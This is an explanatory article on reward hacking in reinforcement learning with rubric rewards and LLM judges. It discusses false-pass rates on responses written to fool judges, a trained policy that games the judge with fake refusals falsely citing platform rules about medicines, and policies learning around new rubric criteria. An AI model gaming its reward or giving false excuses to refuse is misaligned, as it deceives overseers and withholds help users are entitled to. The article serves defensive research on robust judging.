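A judge that can see the right answer may report that a response contains it when it doesn't. For example, if a criterion requires a particular maximum daily dose of paracetamol and the reply says only "take the usual dose", the judge might report the required figure as if the reply had stated it.

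In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a language model extracts the value from the response without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. Where no program can check a criterion, a judge decides by reading the text. The policy in these experiments answers questions about images, but the judge doesn't see the image, so it can't work out the answer itself and credit the response with it.

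The researchers tested these restrictions on 1,000 deliberately bad responses. The table shows false-pass rates in percent.

| Set-up | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Judge also sees the image | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| No limits on what the judge sees | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
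| No check by a program | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

Accuracy on ordinary responses stayed between 94.6% and 95.3% in all four set-ups, so a standard test of the judge would not have shown these differences. The improvements are modest, and 18% of the verdicts on responses written to fool the judge were still false passes.

Hiding information can also make a judge worse. A judge needs a source or a reference answer to detect false claims, and *CARE* got much better decisions with one. The two results are compatible if the correct answer is hidden from a model that only reports a response's content but shown to a model that has to judge whether the response is true.

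Flattery and persuasion don't work on a program, but a program needs a definite value to check, such as a time, a number or a position in an image. About 61% of the criteria in the judge's training data had one. The share would probably be lower for medical and financial advice. The researchers also forbid criteria that only look checkable. For example, a program could confirm that a model wrote "yes" when asked whether a reply is safe, but the model would still be the one judging safety.

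Where no program can decide, a developer can at least keep the safety gate separate from the quality score. Suppose a policy answers the warfarin question with the kind of refusal that fooled GPT-OSS-120B, claiming that platform rules forbid it to discuss medicines. A gate that checks only for harmful advice passes this reply, with some justification. A judge that gives one overall score may accept the excuse and award full marks. With separate quality criteria, the reply still earns no points for the cause, the alternative or the warning.

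This protection is weaker if one model judges all the criteria together, because an excuse that earns a pass on one criterion may earn a pass on the rest. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* treats essential criteria separately when it calculates the reward, but a single model scores them alongside the others. Checking safety in a separate call, preferably to a different model, would make the gate more independent. Wahi's system for revising prompts goes further because its judge can't overrule a failed mechanical check.

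### Is every new rule a new target?

A common objection to all such repairs is that a policy will learn to get around each new rule as it did the old ones. The training curves in *CARE* partly support this. With a fixed rubric, the policy's win rate against the reference answers peaked around step 100 and then fell. Adding two general anti-hacking criteria delayed the decline until about step 220. The curves don't show whether the policy learned to satisfy the two criteria without improving or found loopholes they didn't cover.

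Adding new, sharper criteria throughout training didn't prevent a decline either. With this sharpening alone, the win rate rose quickly, peaked around step 200 and fell. With repairs to existing criteria alone, it stayed fairly stable but at a lower level. It kept rising to step 300 only when the two were combined. This suggests that criteria, including sharper ones, work better when someone keeps revising them.

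A rule can also fail because the judge can't apply it. From the start, Liu and colleagues included warnings about manipulative responses in the judge's instructions, based on tricks they had seen in earlier runs. After discovering the fake refusals, they added rules aimed specifically at them, but GPT-OSS-120B still accepted such responses. Adding more such rules would have given a false sense of security.

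Revising existing criteria avoids some of the problems of adding new ones, since a longer checklist gives the judge more chances to reject a good response. RubricArmor's rubrics for one set of tests grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on average, and its accuracy levelled off after several rounds. However, RubricArmor's attacker was a model following instructions, not a policy shaped by thousands of updates to find what the judge misses.

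The rising curve in *CARE* has a similar limitation. One pass through its 9,000 prompts takes about 94 steps, and a revised criterion takes effect only when its prompt comes up again. In 300 steps, the policy trained on most prompts about three times, so it had at most about two chances to exploit any given revision. A longer run would show whether the revisions still work after the policy has had more training against them.
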